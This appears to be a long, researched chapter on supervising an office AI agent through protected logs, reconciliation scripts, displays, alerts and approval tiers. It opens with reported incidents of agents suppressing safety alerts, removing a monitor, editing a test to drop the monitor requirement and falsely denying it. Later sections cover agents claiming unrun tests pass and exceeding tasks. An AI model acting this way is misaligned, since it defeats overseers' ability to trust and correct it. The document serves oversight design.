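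On 3 October, a researcher told an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol not to post anything in the workplace chat. The agent first decided that this didn't apply to automatic safety alerts, then changed its mind and had them suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received an alert. The agent told the researcher that it had sent no messages but didn't mention the suppressed alerts, which the researcher needed to know about.

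On 6 October, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra moved a piece of software to a new setting and left out the monitor, although another agent had told it never to disable monitoring. It also had the test changed so that a monitor was no longer required. Its final report didn't mention any of this. The user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that the agent said it had not removed a running monitor, and that OpenAI classes this answer as false.

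An operator who relied on either the denial or the test would have been wrong, because both depended on the agent. The code itself showed that the monitor was gone. According to Mynavi News, OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened, but neither reached the severity level that stops an agent automatically.

OpenAI is still trying to work out whether the agents did this because they were too eager to follow instructions or because they have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation," the company said, as quoted in The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Its planned tests include having the models continue repeatedly from the same point, much as the technician does with the refused meeting. OpenAI has also seen several cases of agents starting new software with monitoring switched off. None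 of this shows how often agents do such things in ordinary use, but both models were already available to the public, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

The disclosure is a good reason to avoid general questions like "Did you change anything important?" when checking an agent's work. A specific question like "Which addresses receive the alerts now?" is better because the technician can compare the answer with the settings. He could also skip the question and check the settings directly.

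### Records outside the agent's reach

An agent that can alter its own records can make an honest investigation reach the wrong conclusion. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that investigators who treat an AI system as a possible adversary should consider its transcripts and reasoning untrusted input. He wants companies to protect their recording and display systems for this material as security-critical infrastructure. He says that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left a lot of evidence.

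For the office agent, this mainly means keeping a copy of the log somewhere its tools and credentials can't reach. The harness can send each entry to a second machine as it occurs. The harness's account on that machine should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, and the technician should keep the password for managing the machine off the agent's server. If the log is only on the agent's server, an agent with access to the whole disk could accidentally damage it, for instance while clearing space.

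A hash chain makes later changes to a log easier to detect. Each entry includes a hash computed from its own content and the previous entry's hash. If somebody edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches its content, and the chain breaks from there on. Someone who controlled the whole log could recompute all the hashes, so the technician should save the latest one elsewhere each night, for example in a notebook or an email account the agent doesn't manage.

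The alerts need protection too. In the October case with suppressed alerts, the monitor kept its records, but the staff saw no alerts, just as they would on a day without problems. The firm could send itself a harmless test alert every morning. If it doesn't arrive, someone should check the settings before assuming that nothing went wrong overnight.

A chain like this proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them. If a tool returns "success" for an email that never went out, the log will preserve that wrong result. The chain also can't reveal actions the harness never logged, such as those of a script that kept running after the agent's run ended.

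### A daily reconciliation

The firm can catch some of these errors by checking all of the agent's reported changes every day instead of a few each week. A small script can compare the reported changes each evening with the sent mail, the calendar, the invoicing service and the saved versions of the agent's files, using read-only access. The agent shouldn't do the comparison, because it would be checking its own account.

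First the agent has to list every change it believes it made that day, with the number of the message, appointment or invoice. The script then compares the list with the systems in both directions. On 10 November, the result might look like this:

| Result | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reported and found | 33 | An invoice sent to a customer |
| Reported but not found | 1 | A recurring invoice that the agent claims to have cancelled |
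| Found but not reported | 3 | The declined meeting and two edits to memory |

The agent reported 34 changes and made 36. A person needs to look at four items, which takes a few minutes. The claimed cancellation is the most urgent, because the invoicing service will keep billing the customer. The manager would have learned about the declined meeting that evening even if the client hadn't phoned.

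The script should also compare the changes it finds with the harness log. If the calendar shows a change under the agent's account and the log has no matching call, something has used that account by a route the log doesn't cover. It could be a forgotten script, a colleague who borrowed the login, or someone with a stolen password. The technician should investigate such a change even if the agent's own list includes it, because the log is missing an action and may be missing others.

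The comparison misses changes in any system the script doesn't include, such as a shared drive that the agent can access but nobody added. It can also miss an appointment that the agent created and deleted on the same day, unless the calendar keeps a history. And it can't detect harm that leaves no change behind. In the NordLayer case, a coding assistant sent passwords to an outside company just by reading a file, and a comparison of changes would have found nothing wrong.

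A perfect match doesn't show that a change was right, either. On 20 October, the agent's list and the log could both have matched the new line about Thursday afternoons in the memory file, but only the manager could have pointed out that she had just one dentist's appointment.

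## Presenting the record: activity feeds, summaries and alerts

The office manager could have corrected the rule about Thursday afternoons in seconds if she had seen it. The firm's log contained the rule, its source and every decision that followed from it. But she reads screens built from the log, not the log itself, and every such screen leaves something out.

A screen can hide an entry that is still safely in the log. It may filter out that kind of event, fold several entries into one line, cut a text off after a few words, or put the entry on the fourth page. The 22:30 run that changed a customer's payment terms from 30 to 60 days makes a good test. The log holds the old text, the new text and the email behind the edit. Five common kinds of display might show the office manager this much of it:

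| Display | What it might show of the 22:30 run |
|---|---|
| Raw feed | "22:30:34, write, MEMORY.md, success", with eight calls of the same run above it and six below |
| Grouped timeline | "22:30, mail check, 15 steps" |
| Status dashboard | "48 of 48 runs completed", in green |
| AI-written summary | "Checked the mail and filed one message" |
| Alert | Nothing, because the edit broke no rule |

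Nothing in this table is false, but she couldn't learn from any of it that a customer now had another month to pay.

### Raw feeds and timelines

A raw feed lists every tool call in order, so it leaves out the least. If the office manager spent ten seconds on each of the day's 720 calls, she would need two hours, and all but six minutes of that would go to calls that only read something, not to the 36 that made changes. Ten seconds is also too short for the entries that matter. To judge the new payment terms, she would have to open the email and remember what the firm had agreed.

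Systems with several agents produce even more text. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. (The example comes from a 2025 paper by Will Epperson and colleagues.) The agents had to name the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. They exchanged 90 messages, and checking their steps would have meant reading 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour.

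An operator who reads the feed can still be wrong about what happened. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and describes each step it takes. In one pizza order, the feed listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the agent had added only two. In a harder task, comparing annual passes for an aquarium with day tickets, ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them then got the right answer.

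A grouped timeline puts the calls from each run or subtask under a heading. The office agent's day shrinks to 48 lines, which the manager could read in eight minutes. But the changes are now inside the groups. If the heading gives only the time and type of run, the run that edited the payment terms looks like the ones before and after it.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents a more careful timeline for coding agents, called VibeTrace. Each card covers one subtask and shows its actions as a chain of icons. Clicking an icon opens the underlying record. Compaction counts as an action, so a user could see that the harness had shortened the history just before the agent changed course. Failed actions appear in red. An icon's size depends on how long the action took, and its opacity on how many tokens it used. Slow, token-heavy and failed steps are therefore easy to find, but a memory edit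 that succeeded within a second would probably be a small, faint icon.

Twenty people with experience of coding agents tested these displays against the ordinary logs of OpenCode, the underlying coding agent. With VibeTrace, they answered 95% of the questions about the agent's work correctly. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes a similar test, in which eight people used a new interface and Hermes's own dashboard to answer 14 or 15 questions about each of an agent's runs. Tests like these measure how well people find answers to questions they are given. The office manager has no list of questions when she opens her timeline in the morning, and she may not think to ask whether a customer's terms changed overnight.

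### Status dashboards and complacency

A status dashboard reduces the record to a few colours and figures, such as the number of completed runs, the number of errors and the time of the last run. It makes missing runs easy to spot. But a run that stores a wrong payment term or sends an invoice to the wrong customer still completes without an error. The green light shows only that the agent was running, and the operator may easily take it to mean that the agent did nothing wrong.

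The closest experimental evidence comes from programming. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six small Python tasks with a coding agent. Participants had to run automatic checks on each solution and get a pass before submitting it. The researchers told them at the start that the checks covered only basic functionality. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the checks didn't catch.

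Participants found and fixed 10 of these 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent about 6 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 11 on tasks where they fixed it. Many participants treated a pass as proof despite a warning that it wasn't, and a note in small print under a green light would probably be no more effective.

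The study also offers some evidence that vigilance fades quickly. In each round, one task had a defect that made the checks fail visibly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after that failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 defects were spread across only six participants, and the overall catch rate for silent defects was about the same before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%), so the exact figures are not very reliable. Still, one of the twelve people the researchers interviewed beforehand described the same habit: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

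An office agent gives its operator far more practice in trusting it than this experiment gave its participants. If the agent makes one harmful call every ten days, it makes about 7,000 harmless ones in between. Passi and Singh therefore extend the old warning about reliable automation to agents. In the experiment, skill with the work itself seemed to help. Advanced Python programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small, but the results suggest that the person who checks the office agent should know the firm's customers and invoices, even if she knows little about AI.

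### Summaries written by the agent

Most people would choose a plain-language summary because they can read it in seconds. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much such summaries leave out by comparing the agent's final message with the log of its tool calls in a public collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical final message made four claims. On average, the message referred to about one action in eleven. When the researchers gave a language model only the message and asked it to reconstruct what kinds of action the agent had taken, it recovered about a fifth of the log.

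A summary is meant to leave things out. One that mentioned one action in eleven would cover about 65 of the office agent's 720 daily calls, which is more than enough to include all 36 changes. Its usefulness depends on which calls it covers, and a reader can't tell that from the summary alone. Messages from sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code were only 1.6 percentage points less complete than the others, so the office manager shouldn't expect a noticeably less complete report after a bad night.

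Summaries also tend to make an agent's work look closer to its plan than it was. The agents' final messages matched the sequence of actions in the log fairly well when the agents had followed their stated plans, but shifted towards the plan when they had departed from it. Suppose the office agent plans to check overdue invoices and then send reminders, but stops after the first reminder to deal with an urgent email. Its report could easily read as though it had sent all the reminders.

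Claims about results, which made up about a third of all claims in the study, are especially hard to check. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass", but it had only searched through the test files and never run a test. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that a display could look for the action that would have verified the result and mark the claim if it finds none. This is difficult. When they had a model judge whether the log supported each claim, it agreed with a human reader only 56% of the time and usually erred in the agent's favour.

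### Alerts

With alerts, the operator doesn't have to look at anything until something seems wrong. But alerts omit everything the monitor classifies as normal, and the operator may take the absence of alerts as a sign that all is well.

Suppose that one in 7,200 of the office agent's calls is harmful, or one every ten days, and that a monitor flags 90% of harmful calls and 1% of harmless ones. Over ten days, the monitor would produce about 72 false alerts from the 7,199 harmless calls and an average of 0.9 correct alerts from the harmful one. The manager would receive about seven alerts a day, and only about one in 80 would be correct. By the second month, she would probably no longer read them carefully.

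Most of those false alerts concern calls that only read something. If the monitor considers only calls that change something, and the harmful call is one of them, the result improves a great deal:

| Calls the monitor covers | Calls in ten days | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 7,200 | 72 | 0.9 | 1.2% |
| Changes only | 360 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 20% |

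One alert every two days, of which one in five is correct, is something a busy person can take seriously.

The improvement depends on false alarms being equally common among reads and changes. A monitor may well flag harmless changes more often than harmless reads, and if all 72 false alarms concerned changes, leaving out the reads would remove none of them. Leaving out the reads also misses harm that comes from reading alone, as with the passwords in the NordLayer case. If half of the harmful calls were reads, the monitor would catch only 45% of all harmful calls. The firm could cover the worst harmful reads with a separate, narrow rule that raises an alert whenever the agent opens a file with credentials.

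Even if the monitor catches the original 90% of harmful calls, it misses three or four a year at the assumed rate. For the office agent, a plain list of changes may be a better safeguard than a monitor, since the manager can read all 36 in six minutes at ten seconds each, or in 18 minutes at thirty seconds each. Alerts are worth the interruption mainly for changes that can't wait until she reads the list, such as an unusually large invoice that the customer might pay the same afternoon.

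### Whether a better display helps people find errors

After watching people struggle with the step-by-step feed, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of condensing it. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main steps. The second was a text with citations that explained the answer and linked each part to a screenshot. The third, the specification design, listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Twelve participants, eight of them from the first study, looked at finished runs and decided whether the agent's answer was correct.

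When the answer was wrong, participants recognised this in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each design had its own set of tasks and only 23 judgements, so the best and worst differ by just six judgements. The participants' comments still make this order plausible, because people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the office agent's 22:30 run would look reasonable too, since a good assistant also reads emails, updates notes and files messages.

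The researchers then built a display that linked the specification to the full record, and tested it against the ordinary feed with twelve new participants. With the new display, people found errors about 40 seconds faster and judged 77% of the answers correctly (37 of 48), compared with 73% (35 of 48) with the ordinary feed. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The study is too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy, and participants could use a browser to redo the task, which may have helped them equally with both displays.

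Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this false confidence. A requirement got a tick whenever the agent recorded it as met, even if it hadn't been. A display like this can make the agent's assessment of its own work look like an independent check. The office manager should ask whether each tick on her screen comes from the agent or from the system the agent was supposed to change.

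### The case for showing less, and who decides what to show

Passi and Singh argue that more information is the wrong goal. They did fieldwork in a computational biology lab that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary research tasks. The staff run a task without watching the agent work, then examine the output and the records, much as the office manager has to.

In one task, an agent had to use tracking data from filmed fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a small light on and with it off. The lab's method is to calculate the averages for each fly and then average those across the group. The agent instead used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. By chance that fly moved at about the average speed, so the result fell within the benchmark's tolerance and counted as correct. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically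 wrong". The staff discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had produced the number.

An office agent that copies last month's invoice instead of adding up the hours will get the amount right as long as the customer buys the same number of hours each month. A view that shows only the amount won't reveal the problem until the hours change.

Passi and Singh describe four things a person needs to oversee an agent: adequate knowledge of what it can and can't do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and the ability to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three, but they find that builders favour it anyway, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has a stop button but no real view of the agent's work,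 and who is there mainly to take the blame. They therefore want organisations that deploy agents to give the people supervising them time, training and authority, and to secure a right to the relevant logs before anything goes wrong.

For the display, Passi and Singh recommend actionable rather than exhaustive transparency. They would start from the failures that a user needs to recognise and show the few cues that reveal them while she can still act. Designers often show whatever the system produces easily instead, such as a scrolling list of tool calls. Passi and Singh give the example of a plot of a walking fly's two front legs. The legs should alternate, so a researcher who sees both lines rise together knows, without reading a table of coordinates, that something went wrong earlier in the analysis.

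A comparable cue for the office would be the number of invoices more than 30 days old next to the number of reminders sent. If seven invoices are overdue and only six reminders went out, the manager has a reason to look for the missing reminder. She would then find the effect of the 60-day note, even though the log shows no failed call because the agent never tried to send that reminder. The invoice count has to come from the invoicing service's dates, because if the agent supplied it, the agent would probably omit the seventh invoice because of the same note.

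Whoever selects the cues also decides what the operator will miss. A vendor has more interest in showing completed tasks and hours saved than in showing how often customers had to correct the agent. Even an honest designer can select cues only for failures he has thought of. The benchmark in the fruit-fly case already had a simple, actionable cue, a result within tolerance, and the agent's shortcut passed it. The leg plot can also look plausible when every label is off by one frame, which can happen if the agent moves data between two programming languages that number the frames differently. One participant in the design study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw the same weakness in citations chosen by the agent: "We can only validate by the path they go through".

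The objection is a good one, but it also applies to a complete feed. Nobody reads two hours of tool calls every day with equal care, so a tired reader will skip some, and nobody can say afterwards which ones. People can at least inspect a written filter and argue about it. The danger is greatest when the operator can't see the filter, can't change it and has no access to the record behind it. Passi and Singh advise giving novices alerts and simplified summaries, and experts the detailed traces. That could put the office manager in that position, although she is the one who knows what the firm agreed with its customers.

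Their evidence is a few cases from one lab. It shows that people can miss failures in both the output and the raw log, but it doesn't measure whether well-chosen cues help people catch more of them. The closest test is of the specification display, which mainly affected speed and confidence.

### A view for the office manager

With these findings in mind, the technician could build a page that the manager opens each morning at eight. For the 24 hours that include the 22:30 run, it might look like this:

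| Line on the page | What opens when she clicks on it |
|---|---|
| A customer's payment terms changed from 30 to 60 days. Source: the customer's email. No approval on record. | The old and new text, and the email |
| 5 other changes to memory | The old and new text of each |
| 18 emails sent, 5 appointments moved, 3 messages filed | The items themselves, in the mail and calendar services |
| 4 invoices sent, according to the agent. Unconfirmed, because the invoicing service has not responded since 02:10. | The four calls in the log, and the failed checks |
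| 684 calls that only read something, not shown | The full log |

The page starts with the effects of the agent's actions because the manager can judge "Payment terms changed from 30 to 60 days" more easily than "write, MEMORY.md, success". The payment terms come first because she told the technician to put anything that affects money and lacks an approval at the top. The page should show that rule so that she can change it when it misses something.

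Each line links to its evidence, and wherever possible the evidence comes from the system the agent changed. For a claim about a result, such as "all overdue customers have had a reminder", the link should lead to the check that compared the overdue invoices with the sent mail. If nobody ran that check, the page should mark the claim as unverified. A script can assemble most of these lines from the log and the services. If a language model rewrites them in friendlier words, the numbers and links should still come from the script, since a model may drop a line without anyone noticing.

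The last line of the page accounts for the calls that the page leaves out. The manager can add up the figures to check that they cover all 720 calls. If a filter moves a memory edit into the hidden group, the page's count of changes will no longer match the log. She will seldom open the full log, but the technician can, and so can anyone who suspects that the page omits too much.

The fourth line deals with missing data. A careless design would show four invoices with a green tick, or leave out the invoicing service because it had nothing to report. Participants in the design study valued knowing what the agent had failed to find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that used a yellow question mark for a requirement nobody could confirm and a red cross for one that the evidence contradicted. The office page needs the same distinction for alerts. "No alerts, last check at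 07:58" means that the monitor was working at that time and found no problems, while "no alerts, monitor silent since 02:10" means that nothing has been checked for almost six hours.

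## Showing changes before they take effect

The office manager's morning page lists what the agent has already done. If it sent an invoice to the wrong customer at 02:00, she finds out at 08:00, too late to stop it. She could have stopped it only if the harness had held the invoice and shown it to her first.

### What each kind of preview shows

Suppose the firm raises its hourly rate from €100 to €110, and the manager asks the agent to update 40 recurring invoices. The harness could show her the updates in several ways before they take effect.

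| Preview | What she sees | What she may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in words | "I'll move all recurring invoices to the new rate" | Which invoices the agent will change, and how |
| Dry run | The invoicing service would accept 38 of the 40 changes | Whether the new amounts are right |
| Diff | 38 old amounts next to 38 new ones | Effects outside the compared fields |
| Staging copy | The finished invoices in a copy of the account | Anything the copy isn't connected to |
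| Pull request | A diff with an explanation, test results and colleagues' comments | Effects outside the files it covers |
| Approval queue | Changes that wait until she accepts them | Anything the agent may do without asking |
| Delay | Changes that go ahead at a set time unless she cancels | Everything, if she doesn't look in time |

A plan states only what the agent intends to do, so the manager could approve the sentence in the table without realising that the agent will also raise the price for a customer with a fixed monthly fee of €1,000. A diff, a line-by-line comparison of old and new, would show that customer's fee rising to €1,100, because a program has computed the result. But a diff compares only the fields its developer chose. If the invoicing service automatically emails every customer whose recurring amount changes, the diff won't show the 38 emails that will go out.

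In a dry run, the service checks a request without carrying it out. This would reveal, for example, that two of the accounts are closed, but a wrong price can still pass the check. A staging copy is a second version of the system where the agent can actually make the changes. The manager can open the new invoices there but usually can't see the 38 emails, because technicians disconnect a copy's outgoing mail to keep tests from reaching customers.

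Pull requests come from software development, where colleagues review a proposed change before someone merges it into the shared code. They suit text files, such as a price list or the agent's instructions, much better than appointments or payments.

If the manager goes on holiday and nobody reviews the agent's changes, an approval queue stops invoices from going out, while a delay lets mistakes through. A delay also has to fall within her working hours, because a ten-minute delay at 02:00 gives her no chance to cancel. Both methods need a readable preview of each change.

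Many agents show only the command they propose to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking.

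### Agreeing on a plan

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's experimental browser agent plans a task with its user. The agent asks a question if the task is unclear, then writes a plan as steps in plain language. The user can edit the steps or ask for a new plan, and the agent doesn't start until she accepts one. If it has to change the plan later, it needs her approval again. Plans written as program code would have been more flexible but harder for users to read.

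A separate mechanism, the action guard, checks individual actions while the agent works. The developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the agent must ask the user for approval, but it can scroll without asking because scrolling never is. Clicking a button is labeled maybe irreversible because a click can open a menu or place an order, so a second language model decides whether the user needs to approve it.

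Twelve people tried the system for an hour each. They often edited the plans, mainly to add their own preferences, though three were disappointed when the agent didn't take up their changes. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding items to a shopping cart, while four specifically wanted to approve payments. Three found it excessive to have to approve the new version of a plan after asking for a change to it.

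One participant, who was new to the system, reported being "generally quite lenient on the plans" because of not knowing exactly how it worked. An accepted plan may therefore mean only that the user couldn't judge it. The study was small and didn't measure whether approvals prevented errors. In an automated test, the agent's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when a language model with a human-written solution plan played the user. This shows that a knowledgeable partner can help an agent finish its task, but it isn't evidence that a person would notice a harmful step.

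Plans also take effort to get right. Passi and Singh observe that an agent with little guidance may misread the goal, while spelling out every detail defeats the purpose of delegating the work. The manager could have told the agent to leave fixed-price customers alone, but only if she had thought of them.

### Undo, staging and checkpoints

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed relying less on approval beforehand. They argued in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code for it in advance. Letting the agent act first is reasonable only if someone can reverse a bad result, so GoEX, an experimental program for running agents' actions, tries to pair each action with a way to undo it.

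GoEX can undo database changes in two ways. In one, the language model writes a command that reverses the change, and GoEX can test the original command and the reversal on a small mock database to see whether they cancel out. In the other, the database keeps the change provisional until the user commits it or rolls it back. The second way is more reliable, but it slows the database down and can make other users wait. For files, GoEX can use Git, a version-control program that keeps earlier copies.

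For actions that can't be undone, GoEX limits what the agent can access, which the paper calls damage confinement. A user might let an agent read her email but not send any. The prototype does this crudely, by searching the user's request for a service's name and releasing only that service's credentials. Patil and colleagues describe a design but don't measure how often its undo commands work, and they acknowledge that nobody can unsend an email after a certain time. They also suggest extending dry runs, which usually only predict whether a request will succeed, to show the user the state that would result.

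Later systems have tried to hold back effects that nobody can undo. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent's reversible changes in a shadow copy and puts outgoing actions in an outbox. It releases them only after checking the task as a whole. In the office, this would stop a bad email as well as a bad database entry. But if the agent's fifth step depends on a customer's reply to an email from the first step, the agent can't finish while that email is in the outbox.

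An undo is also more useful if the operator knows beforehand what it would involve. *POLAR* (2026) criticises earlier undo systems because users can examine the recovery steps only after the agent has acted. For the price change, a preview could include the line "To undo this, restore 38 amounts and send 38 corrections", which might well prompt the manager to look more closely. Undo is still rare in research on agents. Ding and colleagues found some form of it in 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, and ways to reverse effects outside the agent were even rarer.

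Coding agents have an advantage here because developers already keep earlier versions of their code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second model replaces most approval prompts. The agent can edit files inside the project folder without a check because the developer can review those edits in version control. A checkpoint, a saved state that a user can return to, gives similar protection during a session. Four participants in the Magentic-UI study asked for something like it so that they could change an earlier step and continue from there. But returning to a checkpoint restores only what it saved, so it can't undo an email the agent has sent since then.

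### What approval rates show about attention

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article put the figure at 93%. About 62% of users have turned off some or all prompts, either by using the mode that bypasses permissions or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

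A high approval rate is weak evidence that people aren't paying attention. Suppose that a user reviews 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and approves 97%. The 30 she rejects could include all 10 harmful requests or none of them.

Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This may mean people read plans more carefully, but a developer can also reject a safe plan because she prefers a different approach.

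In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The drop fits the idea that frequent prompts train people to accept. But Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. People who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would explain some of the decline.

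Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

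Fewer approvals don't always mean less supervision. Digital Watch Observatory's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent continue without approval more often but also interrupt it more often. An agent that works at night doesn't get this supervision, because nobody is there to interrupt it.

People who have to approve an agent's actions can block many unwanted ones if they understand the requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The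 two studies are very different, however. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands, reviewed only 18 actions and had no other work to do.

### Ways to ask less often

If an operator's attention declines with every request, asking about fewer actions can make her safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model but doesn't test it on people. Suppose an operator catches 80% of the harmful actions she reviews when she gets five requests a day, but only 10% when she gets 500. If the five requests include half of all harmful actions, she catches 40% of the total, compared with 10% if she gets 500 requests that include all of them. The benefit depends on which actions she is asked about.

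Grouping requests reduces interruptions but can hide a bad item among good ones. If the manager gets six draft replies to customers with a single "approve all" button, she may read two and accept the rest. Grouping also delays the review. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points rather than all at once at the end.

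Standing rules let people make some decisions in advance. A second group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. They saw about 11 prompts while the agent ran, down from 18, but blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. The main problem was how they answered the prompts, rather than the rules they set. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Participants who were asked to approve every action accepted only 40% of the excessive ones.

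It isn't clear why people with fewer prompts accepted more. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, so the comparison is not fully randomised. But the result is a reason not to assume that people will use the time they save to examine the remaining requests.

Under a system of risk tiers, only the actions that could do the most damage need a person's approval. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, says that requiring approval for every action on live systems made agents nearly useless during incidents. He recommends letting agents read approved data freely, checking reversible changes more closely and requiring approval for irreversible ones.

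Tiers work only if somebody classifies the actions correctly. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools by their descriptions. When a category had a "never" rule, 14% of the tools that belonged in it were not blocked. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a harder problem, which is that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, the office agent might disclose a customer list in two steps that each look routine, by saving the list in a shared folder and, a week later, sending another customer a link to that folder.

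Automatic review uses a second model as the approver, as in Claude Code's auto mode. It doesn't get tired, but it makes mistakes. Anthropic found that it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted, while it blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic also withholds tool results from this model so that malicious text in them can't influence it. In the office, the reviewer would therefore not receive the customer's email that prompted an action.

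Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode, and their choice may depend on the task. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own code but returns to manual review for work that affects other teams. If others do the same, manual sessions will include more of the risky work. Automatic review also has a drawback for operators, who never see an approval request for a harmful action that the reviewer allows.

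### Sorting the office agent's 30 changes

The firm could combine tiers with grouping. On one day, for example, 22 of the agent's 30 outside changes might be easy to reverse, 6 hard to reverse and 2 irreversible.

| Changes | Number | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| 13 messages filed, 5 internal appointments moved, 4 draft replies saved | 22 | Lets them go ahead and lists them on the morning page |
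| 3 routine replies to customers, 2 ordinary invoices, 1 client meeting declined | 6 | Holds them until 9:30 or 15:30, and sends the manager a list an hour earlier |
| 1 quote with confidential prices, 1 permanent deletion of an old mail folder | 2 | Holds them until the manager approves each one |

Strictly speaking, the three replies are irreversible too, but they are in the middle group because the manager can usually correct a mistake in a routine reply with a second email. A second email would not undo the disclosure of confidential prices to a new customer.

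If she spends half a minute on each of the six changes and three minutes on each of the two, the review takes nine minutes. She gets two lists a day and makes 730 approvals a year, compared with 10,950 if the agent asked about every outside change. But customers wait longer, since a reply the agent writes at 16:00 won't go out until the next morning.

The delay should also depend on whether she has opened the list. If she is ill and nobody opens it, the harness should hold the six changes and notify a colleague, because otherwise her absence would count as consent.

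This arrangement would probably have stopped the refusal of the client meeting in November before it took effect. The agent declined the meeting at 11:31, so the refusal would have been on the list at 14:30, along with the rule about Thursday afternoons. The manager would have recognised that the rule came from her old dentist's appointment.

The harness has to sort changes by content as well as type. A reply that offers a customer a discount needs approval, even though most replies don't. The morning page still has to list the 22 changes that take effect immediately, because the manager can easily move a misfiled complaint back to the inbox on the same day, but after two weeks the customer may have gone elsewhere.

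No tier would catch the missing reminder to the customer with 60-day terms, because the agent never proposes to send one. To catch it, the manager would have to see the memory edit before it took effect.

### Tying an approval to one exact change

An approval can be out of date by the time the agent uses it. Suppose the manager approves an invoice for 12 hours at €110, a total of €1,320. Fifteen minutes later, the bookkeeper corrects the timesheet to 10 hours. If the approval covers "the invoice to this customer", the agent can recalculate the amount and send a bill for €1,100 that the manager has never seen. That amount would be correct, but the agent could also send a wrong amount under the same kind of approval.

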